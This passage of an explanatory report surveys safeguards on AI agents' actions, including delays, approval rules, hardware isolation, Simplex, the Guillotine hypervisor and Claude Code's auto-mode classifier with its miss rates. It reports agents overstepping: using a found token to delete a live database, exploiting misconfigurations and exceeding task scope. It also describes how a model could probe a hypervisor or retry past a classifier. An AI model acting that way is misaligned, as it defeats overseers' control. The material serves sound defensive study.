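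The sender sets t by multiplying the desired wait in seconds by the number of squarings a reader's computer can do per second. For a 30-day wait at a million squarings a second, t is about 2.6 trillion. A reader with a chip four times as fast would finish in seven and a half days. The wait also begins only when someone starts computing. Rivest and colleagues suggest that puzzles may suit waits of less than a month, and prefer other methods where precise timing is essential. Hardware speeds are even harder to forecast decades ahead. In *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, a 2019 talk, Rivest congratulates two teams on solving a puzzle from the 1990s that was meant to last about 35 years.

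A more basic drawback of puzzles as a safeguard for AI actions is that nobody can cancel one. A company could lock a password that an agent needs in a puzzle, but once the agent has the puzzle, the company can stop it only by changing whatever the password opens.

Rivest and colleagues' alternative relies on several independent timekeepers. Each publishes a new secret every hour, say, and on request will encrypt data with the secret for a future hour without revealing that secret. The sender divides the message's key into shares using Shamir's method and asks each timekeeper to encrypt one share. Under this k-of-n rule, with five timekeepers and a threshold of three, nobody can read the message early unless at least three cheat, and it still opens on time if two disappear. Rivest and colleagues thought a timekeeper would be simple enough to build into a small tamper-proof device, in effect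 a hardware module with a trusted clock.

### When nobody answers

Compound describes its timelock as "time-delayed, opt-out", meaning that silence counts as consent once a proposal has passed. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, takes the opposite approach in PunkGo, a program that restricts and records what agents do on a user's own computer. The user can require certain actions to wait for a person's approval. If the user also sets a deadline and nobody answers by then, PunkGo treats the silence as a refusal. It also deducts 20% of the budget set aside for the action, to discourage agents from flooding people with requests.

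Suppose, using the earlier approval figures, that one person has a 90% chance of seeing a notice in time and lets a bad action through 5% of the time after seeing it. If silence means consent, a bad action gets through 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 14.5% of the time. If silence means refusal, it gets through only when the person sees it and wrongly approves it, which happens 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5% of the time. But 10% of good actions then stall because nobody answers, whereas none stall under the consent rule, assuming the person never objects to a good action.

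With three independent people, any one of whom can cancel, the false approval rate under the consent rule falls to 0.145³, or about 0.3%, and good actions still go ahead. This is a strong argument for the consent rule, since adding watchers makes it safer without requiring any of them to respond to routine requests. But the argument depends heavily on their independence. If the notices all land in a spam folder, or an agent turns them off, all three people stay silent and the action proceeds. The refusal rule fails closed, so the same fault would block the action.

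Sometimes the people who would approve an action or object to it may be dead. The American Minuteman nuclear missile system reportedly allowed for this by having a single launch vote start a timer that other crews could interrupt. If an attack had destroyed the other control centres, a surviving crew could still launch, and if the vote was unauthorised, the other crews had time to stop it. Treating silence as consent makes sense there only if failing to act could be as disastrous as acting wrongly, which is true of few database deletions.

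*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a "defer" instruction that lets an action resume if a stated condition, such as a completed security check, is met by a deadline. Otherwise the system evaluates the action again, and may pause it or refer it to a person. Tallam's separate "pause" instruction is riskier. It can include a timeout, and Tallam defines it so that the agent resumes when either the condition is met or the timeout runs out. If a safety check stalled, the action could proceed before the check finished, unless a later check stopped it.

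In Compound, silence counts as consent only after a majority has voted in favour, which is much safer than counting it as consent from the start. When an agent requests a high-impact action that nobody has approved, silence should normally count as refusal.

### Checking again when the wait ends

A deletion that was right when it was approved may be wrong by the time it takes effect. During the delay, someone may move live data onto the storage volume, or the person who approved the deletion may lose the authority to approve it. Such changes become more likely as the delay gets longer.

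Timelock contracts check very few conditions before executing an action. The code explained in *compound v2 proposal execution and timelock* confirms that the exact action is in the queue, that its execution time has arrived and that its 14-day grace period has not ended. These checks do not test whether the reasons for the action still hold.

PunkGo does a more thorough check when a person approves an action on hold. It sends the action back through its full set of checks, because the agent's permissions may have changed during the hold. But PunkGo is seriously limited as an enforcement point because it records actions and does not carry them out. To submit a command, an agent has to include the command's exit code and a hash of its output, which exist only after the command has run. If the command deletes a file, a hold at that stage can delay only the record of the deletion. To prevent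 harm, the hold has to apply before the action reaches the actuator.

Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, specify a stricter system for their employer, the security company Chengdu Havenlon. Approval produces a record of the exact action, the policy versions applied, the evidence considered and how long the decision is valid, but the agent cannot act until the system issues an execution grant, a single-use permission for that action. When the agent tries to use the grant, the enforcement point checks that the action, policy versions, evidence and other relevant circumstances still match the record, that the evidence is still valid and that the policies still permit the action. If anything has changed, the agent needs a new decision.

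The check and the effect also have to happen as a single step. If a system finds at 9:00:00 that a volume is unused and deletes it at 9:00:02, someone could have started using it in between. Wu and colleagues require the system to run the final check, use up the grant and carry out the protected effect as one indivisible operation. A last-minute cancellation then stops the action if it comes first, and otherwise can't change the outcome.

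They tested these rules with a small program for financial transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous attempts to use one grant produced exactly one transfer. In another 100 trials, an attempt to use a grant raced an attempt to revoke it, and every trial ended in a valid state. The program kept its grants in memory and produced only a test effect, so the trials show that programmers can implement the rules, but not that a bank or hosting company could apply them to its existing systems. Making the check and the effect indivisible would be much harder if the deletion happened on another company's servers.

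Long waits are difficult under these rules because a decision can't remain valid for longer than the evidence behind it. If a deletion depends on a backup check that is valid for one hour, a grant issued at the start of a two-day wait will expire before the wait ends. It would be better to start the wait when the agent proposes the action, then collect fresh evidence and issue the grant at the end. If the new evidence leads anyone to change the action, the wait should start again so that people have two days to object to the new version.

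### Waits in use

Cloud companies make customers wait before deleting an encryption key, because losing the key makes everything encrypted with it unreadable. Amazon Web Services, for example, has long required a wait of 7 to 30 days. The key stops working during the wait, so any program that still needs it fails while the customer can still cancel the deletion. People who missed the deletion notice are much more likely to spot broken software. Any outage ends once the customer cancels the deletion and re-enables the key.

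In November 2026, Anthropic adopted a waiting period for using a new AI model to improve later ones, a much less clearly defined kind of action. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for laws that include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on improving future models' capabilities, according to the essay as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Amodei calls this an experiment and suggests a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

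Häggström, a mathematician, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even if AI went through six more generations before escaping human control, and each wait delayed progress by the full 14 days, the total delay would be 84 days. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect a shorter delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives their median estimate that keeping up the 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, they estimate a delay of about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. The forecasters support the method, partly because it gives companies practice, but want a longer wait.

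These estimates measure only how much later the milestones would arrive. A wait could do more good if people used it to test the model and kept the model out of capabilities research when they found a problem. Anthropic's pledge sets the length of the wait but doesn't require the model to pass a test before it ends. Anthropic also enforces its own wait and could shorten it. Under Amodei's legal proposal, an outside agency could lengthen the wait even if the company wanted to proceed.

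## Keeping the equipment that acts on separate hardware

Suppose an AI agent controls a pump that fills a tank with flammable liquid. A float on an arm sits near the top of the tank. If the liquid lifts the float, the arm opens a switch in the wire that powers the pump, and the pump stops. This works even if the agent misjudges the level, an attacker has taken over its computer, or a stuck level sensor makes the control room screen show a half-empty tank.

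Supporters of hardware isolation argue that a limit like this holds even when the AI, its software and its operators' screens are all wrong. Unlike threshold approval or an execution delay, the float switch needs no one's attention. It also responds in a fraction of a second, which matters when an AI runs machinery. The nine government agencies behind CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) warn that when AI directly influences control, "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them." (CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment.)

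A float switch is also simple enough to test thoroughly. An engineer can lift the float and watch the pump stop, but nobody can try every input a language model might receive.

The switch's simplicity also limits what it can do. It responds only to the height of the liquid, so it would not stop the agent from pumping in the wrong liquid or draining the tank into a river. Hardware limits work best where a simple device can detect approaching harm by measuring something like pressure, temperature, speed or position.

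Digital actions rarely offer such a measurement, so hardware isolation has to take other forms. A security module that holds a company's payment key could keep its own running total of payments and refuse to sign for more than $10,000 a day. A company could also back up its data on a disk that a person has to plug in. At PocketOS, the agent would still have deleted the live database, but it could not have deleted a backup on an unplugged disk.

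### Degrees of separation

Engineers can put a check at several distances from the AI. The table starts with the weakest separation.

| Where the separation lies | What it stops | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A check inside the agent's own program | Ordinary mistakes by the model | Anything that alters the program or its settings, including the agent |
| A separate process on the same computer | Faults confined to the agent's program | Control of the operating system, or a route around the check |
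| A separate computer | Takeover of the agent's entire computer | Shared passwords, or a flaw in the checking software |
| A one-way data link out of the plant | Every command sent back along that link | Another connection into the plant, or a person who follows bad advice |
| A separate electrical path to the actuator | Any command that would exceed the limit, whichever computer sends it | Harm within the limit, a worn-out part or someone who rewires it |

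A confirmation prompt in a coding tool is often a check inside the agent's own program. If the agent can edit the file that turns confirmations on, the check is little stronger than an instruction.

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a checker, developed by Fatmi's company, that runs as a separate process, meaning that the operating system keeps it apart from other running programs. The agent submits a proposed action, the checker compares it with a policy, and the program that carries out actions accepts only those with a signed permit from the checker. The check took a median of about 2 milliseconds, and under 10 milliseconds in 95% of cases. All 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly failed, as did all 10,000 attempts to reuse an old permit for a new action.

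Fatmi also reports "coverage" of 0.9993 in normal operation, which is hard to reconcile with those zeros. By the paper's own definition, it means that about 7 in 10,000 attempts ran without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberately introduced faults and malformed requests, but a system that fails closed should refuse those too. The tests also ran on one workstation, where anyone who controlled the operating system could have read the checker's signing key or replaced the checker. Finally, the tests used a program built to require permits, whereas a hosting service that accepts an ordinary token would run the agent's command without a permit.

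Moving the checker to a separate computer protects it if the agent's computer is compromised. The checker's computer holds the credential and the only connection to the actuator, so neither can be taken from the agent's computer. However, Railway's API ran on a different computer from Cursor and still deleted the volume, because the agent had a valid token. Separation also provides less protection if both computers trust the same administrator accounts. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) identifies shared credentials as one way for attackers to move from a company's office network into its plant.

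A one-way data link goes further by removing the return path. A transmitter at the plant sends flashes of light down a fibre to the AI's computer. That end has only a receiver, so the computer cannot send a signal back. The AI can read every sensor in the plant but cannot command any of its machines. A practical drawback is that most network software expects a reply confirming that data has arrived, and the link cannot carry one. The link also blocks good commands along with bad ones, so the AI can only give advice for people to act on.

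Network rules can resemble a one-way link without providing the same protection. In January 2026, eight agencies recommended in the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* that every connection start from inside the plant. This prevents outside computers from opening connections, but most connections carry data both ways once they are open. If a plant's controller requests a valve setting from an outside AI and applies the reply automatically, the AI controls the valve. According to Ginter's *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance*, the agencies also cover hardware that enforces a single direction. Ginter writes for a company that sells such hardware.

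The float switch is separate from the agent's controller, and current must pass through both to reach the pump, so either can stop the pump but neither can run it alone. This arrangement is safe because a stopped pump is safe. If the pump supplied cooling water to a reactor, cutting its power could cause a disaster, and the engineer would need a device that kept it running. The designer of a hardware limit therefore has to decide first which state is safe.

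### Industrial safety systems and interlocks

Chemical plants and refineries apply the same idea on a larger scale with safety instrumented systems, which have their own sensors, controllers and means of stopping the process. Such a system is idle most of the time and forces the plant into a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit.

The tank might have three level sensors that the AI does not use. When at least two of them read above 280 centimetres, the safety controller cuts power to a valve on the inlet pipe. Electricity holds this valve open against a spring, which closes it when the power goes off. A broken cable or a dead controller also closes the valve, so many faults in the safety system stop the filling instead of leaving the tank unprotected.

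The 2-of-3 rule works like threshold approval, with sensors in place of people. If each sensor independently has a 1% chance of missing a high level, at least two will miss it only about 0.03% of the time. The rule also prevents one faulty sensor from halting production.

Engineers rate a safety system by the chance that it fails when the plant needs it. International standards define four levels of reliability for systems that have to act only rarely. The lowest level permits between one failure in 10 demands and one in 100, and each higher level is ten times stricter. Much depends on testing, because a valve that has rusted open looks normal until someone tries to close it. If hidden faults arise at a rate of λ per year and staff test the valve every T years, a fault will on average have existed for half the interval by the next test. The chance of finding the valve broken when it's needed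 is therefore about

λ × T / 2.

With one hidden fault every 50 years (λ = 0.02) and a yearly test, this is 1%. Testing every six months halves it.

Suppose the AI would overfill the tank once a year if nothing stopped it. A safety system that fails 1% of the time reduces that to one overflow a century. But suppose the safety system reads the same level sensor as the AI, and one in ten of the AI's errors occurs because that sensor has stuck. The safety system then misses all of those errors and 1% of the others, so it fails 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 10.9% of the time, and the tank overflows about once every nine years. A stuck sensor that defeats both systems is a common-cause failure, and the safety system should have its own sensors to avoid it.

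The result also depends on how often the AI makes dangerous errors. An agent rewarded for filling tanks quickly might run them closer to the limit and trigger the safety system ten times a year. Even with separate sensors, the same calculation would then give an overflow every ten years. Operators should treat each activation as a near miss and explain it, even if the safety system worked.

Physical interlocks are simpler still, and make a dangerous combination of states mechanically or electrically impossible. Opening a microwave oven's door, for example, breaks the circuit. In a factory, the key to a robot's cage may sit in the robot's power switch, which releases the key only when the switch is off. A technician takes the key into the cage, and neither a person nor an AI that controls every computer in the building can turn the robot on until the key is back in the switch. A software rule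 against starting the robot while the cage is open is cheaper to install, but it depends on the program being correct. The designers of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine relied on software for protections that earlier machines had in hardware, and the machine gave several patients massive overdoses.

Most modern safety controllers are themselves computers, and attackers have written malware, known as Triton or Trisis, for at least one model. A float switch has no software to attack, but it can't combine three readings or record what triggered it.

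### Simplex

A safety system usually protects a plant by stopping it, which is expensive and sometimes dangerous. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed an alternative, the Simplex architecture, so that engineers could use complex control software without having to trust it.

Simplex has a complex controller, a simple controller and a switch that selects which of them runs the equipment. The switch normally selects the complex controller, which could be an AI, because it performs better. The simple controller's performance is mediocre, but engineers can verify that it will keep the equipment safe if it takes over while the equipment's state is within a known region. The switch monitors the equipment and hands control to the simple controller before the state leaves that region.

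The handover has to come early enough for the simple controller to succeed. On the tank, suppose the AI adjusts the inflow to match a factory's expected demand, and the simple controller just closes the inlet when the level is high and opens it when the level is low. The liquid can rise by at most v centimetres a second. The switch checks the level every d seconds, the inlet takes c seconds to close, and the sensor may read up to e centimetres too low. If the tank overflows at height H, the AI may stay in charge only while

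reading + v × (d + c) + e < H.

With H = 300, v = 1, d = 1, c = 10 and e = 2, the AI loses control when the reading reaches 287. Waiting until 295 would be too late, even though the tank would not yet have overflowed.

The factory keeps receiving liquid throughout, so a false alarm reduces efficiency somewhat instead of causing a shutdown. The engineers also have to verify only the simple controller and the switch. The company can replace the AI with a new model every month without repeating that work, provided the new model can't do anything to the equipment that the old one couldn't.

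That condition is easy to break. If someone gives the AI control of a second inlet pipe, the liquid may rise at 2 centimetres a second, and a handover at 287 would no longer prevent an overflow. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurately the engineers have estimated the equipment's worst behaviour. Simplex also requires a simple controller that can recover the system after a handover. This is easy for a tank, but a lorry on an icy bend may have few states from which any simple rule can recover, in which case the AI would spend much of its time switched off.

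Simplex does not require separate hardware. If the AI, the simple controller and the switch all run on one computer, an attacker who controls that computer can disable the switch. For hardware isolation, engineers would have to put the switch and the simple controller on a separate machine with its own sensors, and wire the actuator so that the AI's commands pass through the switch.

### Strong links and weak links

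A nuclear weapon has to stay safe even when an accident may have destroyed its controls. In a burning aircraft, the weapon's insulation may melt and stray currents may run through its wiring. No controller can be relied on to survive that and still work correctly, so American designers built safety into how the parts themselves behave.

Nuclear weapon designers enclose the firing circuit in a barrier that keeps out electrical energy. Electricity is meant to pass through the barrier only via switches called strong links, which block it unless they receive a specific pattern of signals. The designers choose patterns that a short circuit or lightning strike is extremely unlikely to produce. A weapon typically has two strong links, one that responds to a deliberate human command and one that responds to the conditions of a real flight, so a mistaken command on the ground would not close both.

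A hot enough fire would eventually destroy the strong links and might leave a path through the barrier. The designers therefore add weak links, components that the weapon needs in order to fire and that fail permanently at a lower temperature. They place the weak links close to the strong links so that both heat up together and the weak links disable the weapon before the heat can destroy the strong links.

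An engineer could borrow both ideas for AI. The signal that enables a high-impact action should differ from anything the system produces in ordinary work, so that a software fault or misdirected command can't trigger the action by chance. An actuator that opens a floodgate might require a long pattern from a device the operator carries, instead of the same "on" message that starts a fan. Security modules that erase their keys when someone opens the case already work much like weak links, because tampering destroys the ability to act before it can expose the key.

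The analogy has limits. Strong links guard mainly against accidents such as lightning, but an agent might search for the right pattern. If it found the pattern stored in a file, as the PocketOS agent found its token, the strong link would offer no protection. Weak links also suit only equipment that nobody needs after an emergency. It is good for a fire to disable a weapon permanently, but a hospital ventilator shouldn't stop permanently when it overheats.

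### Guillotine

Safety systems, Simplex and strong links all restrict the equipment. Guillotine, the proposal whose voting rule makes restrictions harder to loosen than to tighten, isolates the AI model instead. It is a hypervisor, which runs other software in a confined space and controls its access to the rest of the machine. Mickens and colleagues presented it at a 2025 workshop as a design they have not built, with no measurements or tests in the paper.

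On most computers that use a hypervisor, the hypervisor and the software it confines take turns running on the same processor cores. Both leave traces in shared components such as caches, which hold recently used data. By timing its own operations, the confined software can sometimes infer what the hypervisor has been doing, and a capable model might use that information to plan an escape.

Guillotine avoids this by giving the model and the hypervisor different cores and different memory. The model's cores have no wiring to the hypervisor's memory and no instructions for reaching the hypervisor's cores. A hypervisor core has nearly complete access in the other direction and can pause the model, read and change its memory, run it one instruction at a time or cut its power. It also locks the model's memory so that the model cannot add new program code while running, which Mickens and colleagues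 intend as a barrier to self-improvement.

The model reaches the outside world only through channels called ports, each for one device. To send a command to a motor, for example, it would go through these steps:

1. The model writes the request into a small area of memory that it shares with the hypervisor.
2. This sends a signal to a hypervisor core. A filter limits how often such signals can arrive, so that the model can't overwhelm the core with them.
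3. The hypervisor core records and examines the request.
4. If the request is acceptable, the hypervisor core operates the motor itself, then writes the result back into the shared area.

The model never has a direct connection to the motor, so the hypervisor can block its commands. The difficult part is the judgement in the third step. Mickens and colleagues write that the core acts "if the request is reasonable" and leave identifying suspicious behaviour to a detector that they treat as a black box. They sketch several possibilities for the detector, such as filtering the model's outputs or interrupting its calculations when they become dangerous. If the detector misses a harmful command, Guillotine will carry it out.

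Isolation could also slow a large model down, because graphics processors do most of its calculations and in Guillotine the model has to reach even these through monitored ports. Mickens and colleagues acknowledge that their system would make models more expensive to run, but do not estimate by how much.

When the detector or the administrators see a problem, they can move the model to a stricter level of isolation.

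| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Standard | The model uses its monitored ports normally |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or keeps more detailed logs |
| Severed | The model loses all its ports but keeps running, so that the hypervisor can examine it |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches physically disconnect the cables in a way that people can reverse |
| Decapitation | As offline, but the system damages the cables, so people have to replace them |
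| Immolation | Fire, flooding or another physical method destroys the machines and supporting equipment |

The administrators use a console with its own wiring to the hypervisor cores. The console and the cores regularly exchange a short message called a heartbeat. The system goes offline if either side stops receiving the heartbeat or if the hypervisor detects an error in its own software. An attacker who cuts the console's cable therefore shuts the model down instead of leaving it running unsupervised.

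A heartbeat shows that a core is running, but not that its software has not been compromised, so a model that had taken over the hypervisor could keep sending heartbeats. To make such a takeover less likely, Mickens and colleagues propose keeping the hypervisor small and mathematically proving its code correct. Before loading a model, the console would also verify that it is connected to genuine Guillotine hardware and software. People would inspect the machines regularly, partly because a model might persuade a technician to install extra equipment.

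Going offline is a good response for a chatbot but a poor one for an AI that runs machinery. Mickens and colleagues include industrial equipment among the things a Guillotine port could control. If a model lost power while filling a tank, the inlet valve might stay open. The plant would still need its own safety system or simple controller, which Guillotine does not provide.

### Official guidance for industrial plants

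The December 2025 guidance covers existing plants, where companies are adding AI to equipment that may be decades old. The nine agencies behind it come from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They distinguish between predictive models, which companies already use close to machinery for tasks such as spotting faults, and large language models, which they expect companies to use mostly in business offices. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants.

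CISA and its partners recommend pushing data out of the plant network to the AI, so that the AI has no lasting access to the plant. If the data goes to a business network, they recommend one-way transfer. In their example, a model predicts from read-only data when equipment will need maintenance. A bad prediction might lead staff to replace a part too early, but the model can't operate the equipment.

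For AI with more power, the agencies advise operators to limit active control without a human in the loop, both for safety and because the AI may respond too slowly for the process. A person would usually be even slower, so human approval can't work for decisions needed within milliseconds, and conventional controllers have to keep making them. Where an AI does rewrite a controller's instructions, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to decide when a person steps in.

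They also want every process that uses AI to be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should set thresholds in advance for abandoning the AI, for instance if its performance drops too far. This resembles Simplex, but lacks the calculation of whether the handover comes early enough. Under section 4.2 of the guidance, operators should update their existing safety and emergency plans to cover the new ways an AI can fail and the steps for bypassing or replacing it.

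A manual fallback works only if people can still run the plant by hand, and CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI may lose that skill. They suggest training staff to check the AI against other evidence, including vibration, temperature and their own senses. A company that halves its control room staff to save money may not have enough people left to run the plant by hand.

The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies mention safety instrumented systems only in passing. They don't say that these systems must run on hardware the AI cannot reach, which is the most important requirement for hardware isolation. An operator could follow much of section 4.2 by writing good procedures, even if the AI and the safety controller shared a network. Later guidance from 2026 deals more with network connections and emergencies. NCSC and its partners ask whether operators have a tested procedure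 for working manually if a connection fails, and whether a failure in an office system could shut down the plant. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* reports that CI Fortify, an American initiative, asks operators to prepare to disconnect from the internet and their suppliers while keeping essential services going.

Companies may be adopting AI faster than they can follow such advice. Lee (2026) argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that industrial use of AI is growing faster than the security monitoring of plants, though Lee runs a company that sells such monitoring. Researchers are also exploring more active roles for AI. Pogorelec (2026) describes in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* an experimental agent that looks for signs of an intrusion in six counts of network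 traffic and decides whether to reboot a live industrial process. A reboot might remove an attacker, but a mistaken one would interrupt the process needlessly, so the equipment needs to stay safe whichever choice the agent makes.

The agencies' assumptions about what an AI might do have also changed. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote with CISA and the National Security Agency, lists unauthorised manipulation of physical actuators as a possible incident. It advises developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports similar behaviour in an isolated test laboratory, where agents worked through unfamiliar industrial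 networks and moved physical equipment. People misconfigure firewalls and access rules, but a float switch wired directly to a pump has no network settings for an agent to exploit.

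## Automatic checks and recoverable actions in place of human approval

A mechanical safeguard such as a float switch can't distinguish a good database command from a bad one, so makers of software agents have mostly relied on asking the user, with discouraging results. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high rate alone proves little. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval, which suggests that they do read and object when the question seems worth their time.

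Many people also turn off approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which is almost the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. A company that requires approval for every action may therefore be less protected than one that requires it only for important actions.

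Supporters of the rival approach want automatic checks on routine actions and systems designed so that mistakes are easy to reverse. Approval lowers the share of harmful requests that get through, while easy recovery limits the damage from each one, including those a careful approver would have missed. In the earlier example, if a good backup cut the cost of a mistaken deletion from $1 million to $1,000, the expected loss per request would fall from $100 to 10 cents, far less than the $5 it costs to have someone read the request.

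### How auto mode works

In auto mode, a second AI model called the classifier decides whether Claude's actions may go ahead. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists auto mode as the default for interactive sessions in recent versions of Claude Code.

Some actions skip the classifier. Claude can read and search files freely, and it can edit most files in the project folder because the user can review those edits later. Users' rules that allow narrow commands, such as running a particular test, still apply, but auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let any program run. Most other actions, including web requests and other shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), go to the classifier.

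Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the results that tools return, because attackers can hide instructions in them. As a result, the classifier often can't check facts. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 4127, the classifier doesn't have the list showing whose job that is. Anthropic has since given it a few extra facts, such as whether a code repository is public.

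The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the same evidence before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second cut this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

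In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might have asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) without agreeing to let it overwrite the code's shared history.

Auto mode has rules that users can't override, which Anthropic calls hard denies. The built-in one blocks sending code, secrets or other sensitive data to outsiders. To send such data, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Users can override other rules by requesting the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" permits overwriting the branch's history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't.

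The classifier is a model that interprets written rules, so it could fail to recognise that an action breaks one, even a hard deny. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends adding a separate deny rule to the settings that an organisation controls. Ordinary software applies this rule before the classifier sees the command.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if there is no user to ask. A user who gets a prompt at that point has more reason to read it than someone facing their hundredth routine request. If the classifier gives no usable verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

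The limit on blocks restricts retries but doesn't make them safe. If an agent kept attempting something harmful and each attempt independently had a 17% chance of getting through, it would succeed within three attempts about 43% of the time. Real attempts would resemble one another, so an agent that failed once would be more likely to fail again. Anthropic also instructs Claude not to work around a block.

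Among other things, Anthropic designed the classifier to stop an agent from using a credential it happened to find, as one did at PocketOS. But auto mode checks only what Claude Code is about to do, so Railway's API would still have accepted the same token from Cursor or any other program.

### Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 means damage as serious as deleting rows from a live database. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

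The comparison would be stronger if Anthropic had published how often its systems flagged each kind of session. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for instance, serious harm would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, which reverses the result. Users also chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. Because users' broad rules stay active in manual mode, some harmful commands may have run without a prompt. The figures are therefore better evidence against manual approval as people use it than against careful review. Anthropic's controlled study of 1,053 paid testers avoids the problem of users choosing their mode, because it compared people and auto mode on the same dangerous commands.

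Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the attacks that succeeded to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo then tested the improved classifier on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

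Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Those sets include attacks Anthropic studied while improving the classifier, so the result on unseen attacks is better evidence that the improvements will work on new attacks. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed its attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses.

Anthropic was testing its own product. Its results might suggest less caution, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Some customers also keep human review for some tasks. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at Nuro who uses auto mode for all coding, but returns to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code, and reads each review before it goes out.

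### When the user never states the limits

Outside researchers have measured much higher miss rates on deliberately vague requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cleaning up old files, without specifying exactly what it could change. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the task allowed. One reason was that the classifier doesn't check edits to project files, which made up 36.8% of the actions that changed anything. When the usual command for a clean-up was unavailable, agents often edited the files that recorded the system's state instead. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the harmful actions it did check.

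In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same tasks to find out why checkers fail. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, OpenAI Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the limit the agent exceeded did not appear in the user's request or in anything the tools had returned. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old experiment files without mentioning that colleagues' files were off limits.

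The researchers then added a statement of what the agent was allowed to change and had the checkers judge the same actions again. Miss rates fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and 20–26% for Codex, and the checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the statement included, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

The original tests were therefore partly unfair, because checkers can't reliably enforce limits they haven't been given. A human approver who knew whose files they were could do better, but writing the limits down once takes much less attention than approving every command. The improvement may be smaller in practice, because Yang and colleagues derived their statements from the answer key, and a company's own rules are likely to have gaps.

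Clear limits did not prevent every error. In one run, Codex's checker approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had itself rated as poorly authorised. In 15 of those cases, its stated reasons included that the action was reversible, limited or small. Recoverability may justify skipping an approval prompt for something the user wants, but not doing something the user has ruled out.

### Running the command before judging it

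A command's effects may not be clear from its text. Programmers often type "make clean" to remove temporary files, but the command runs whatever instructions the project has stored under that name, and those could delete the source code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a checker built to deal with this problem. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's sandbox, runs the command there with the network turned off, and gives a second model a short report of what changed. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

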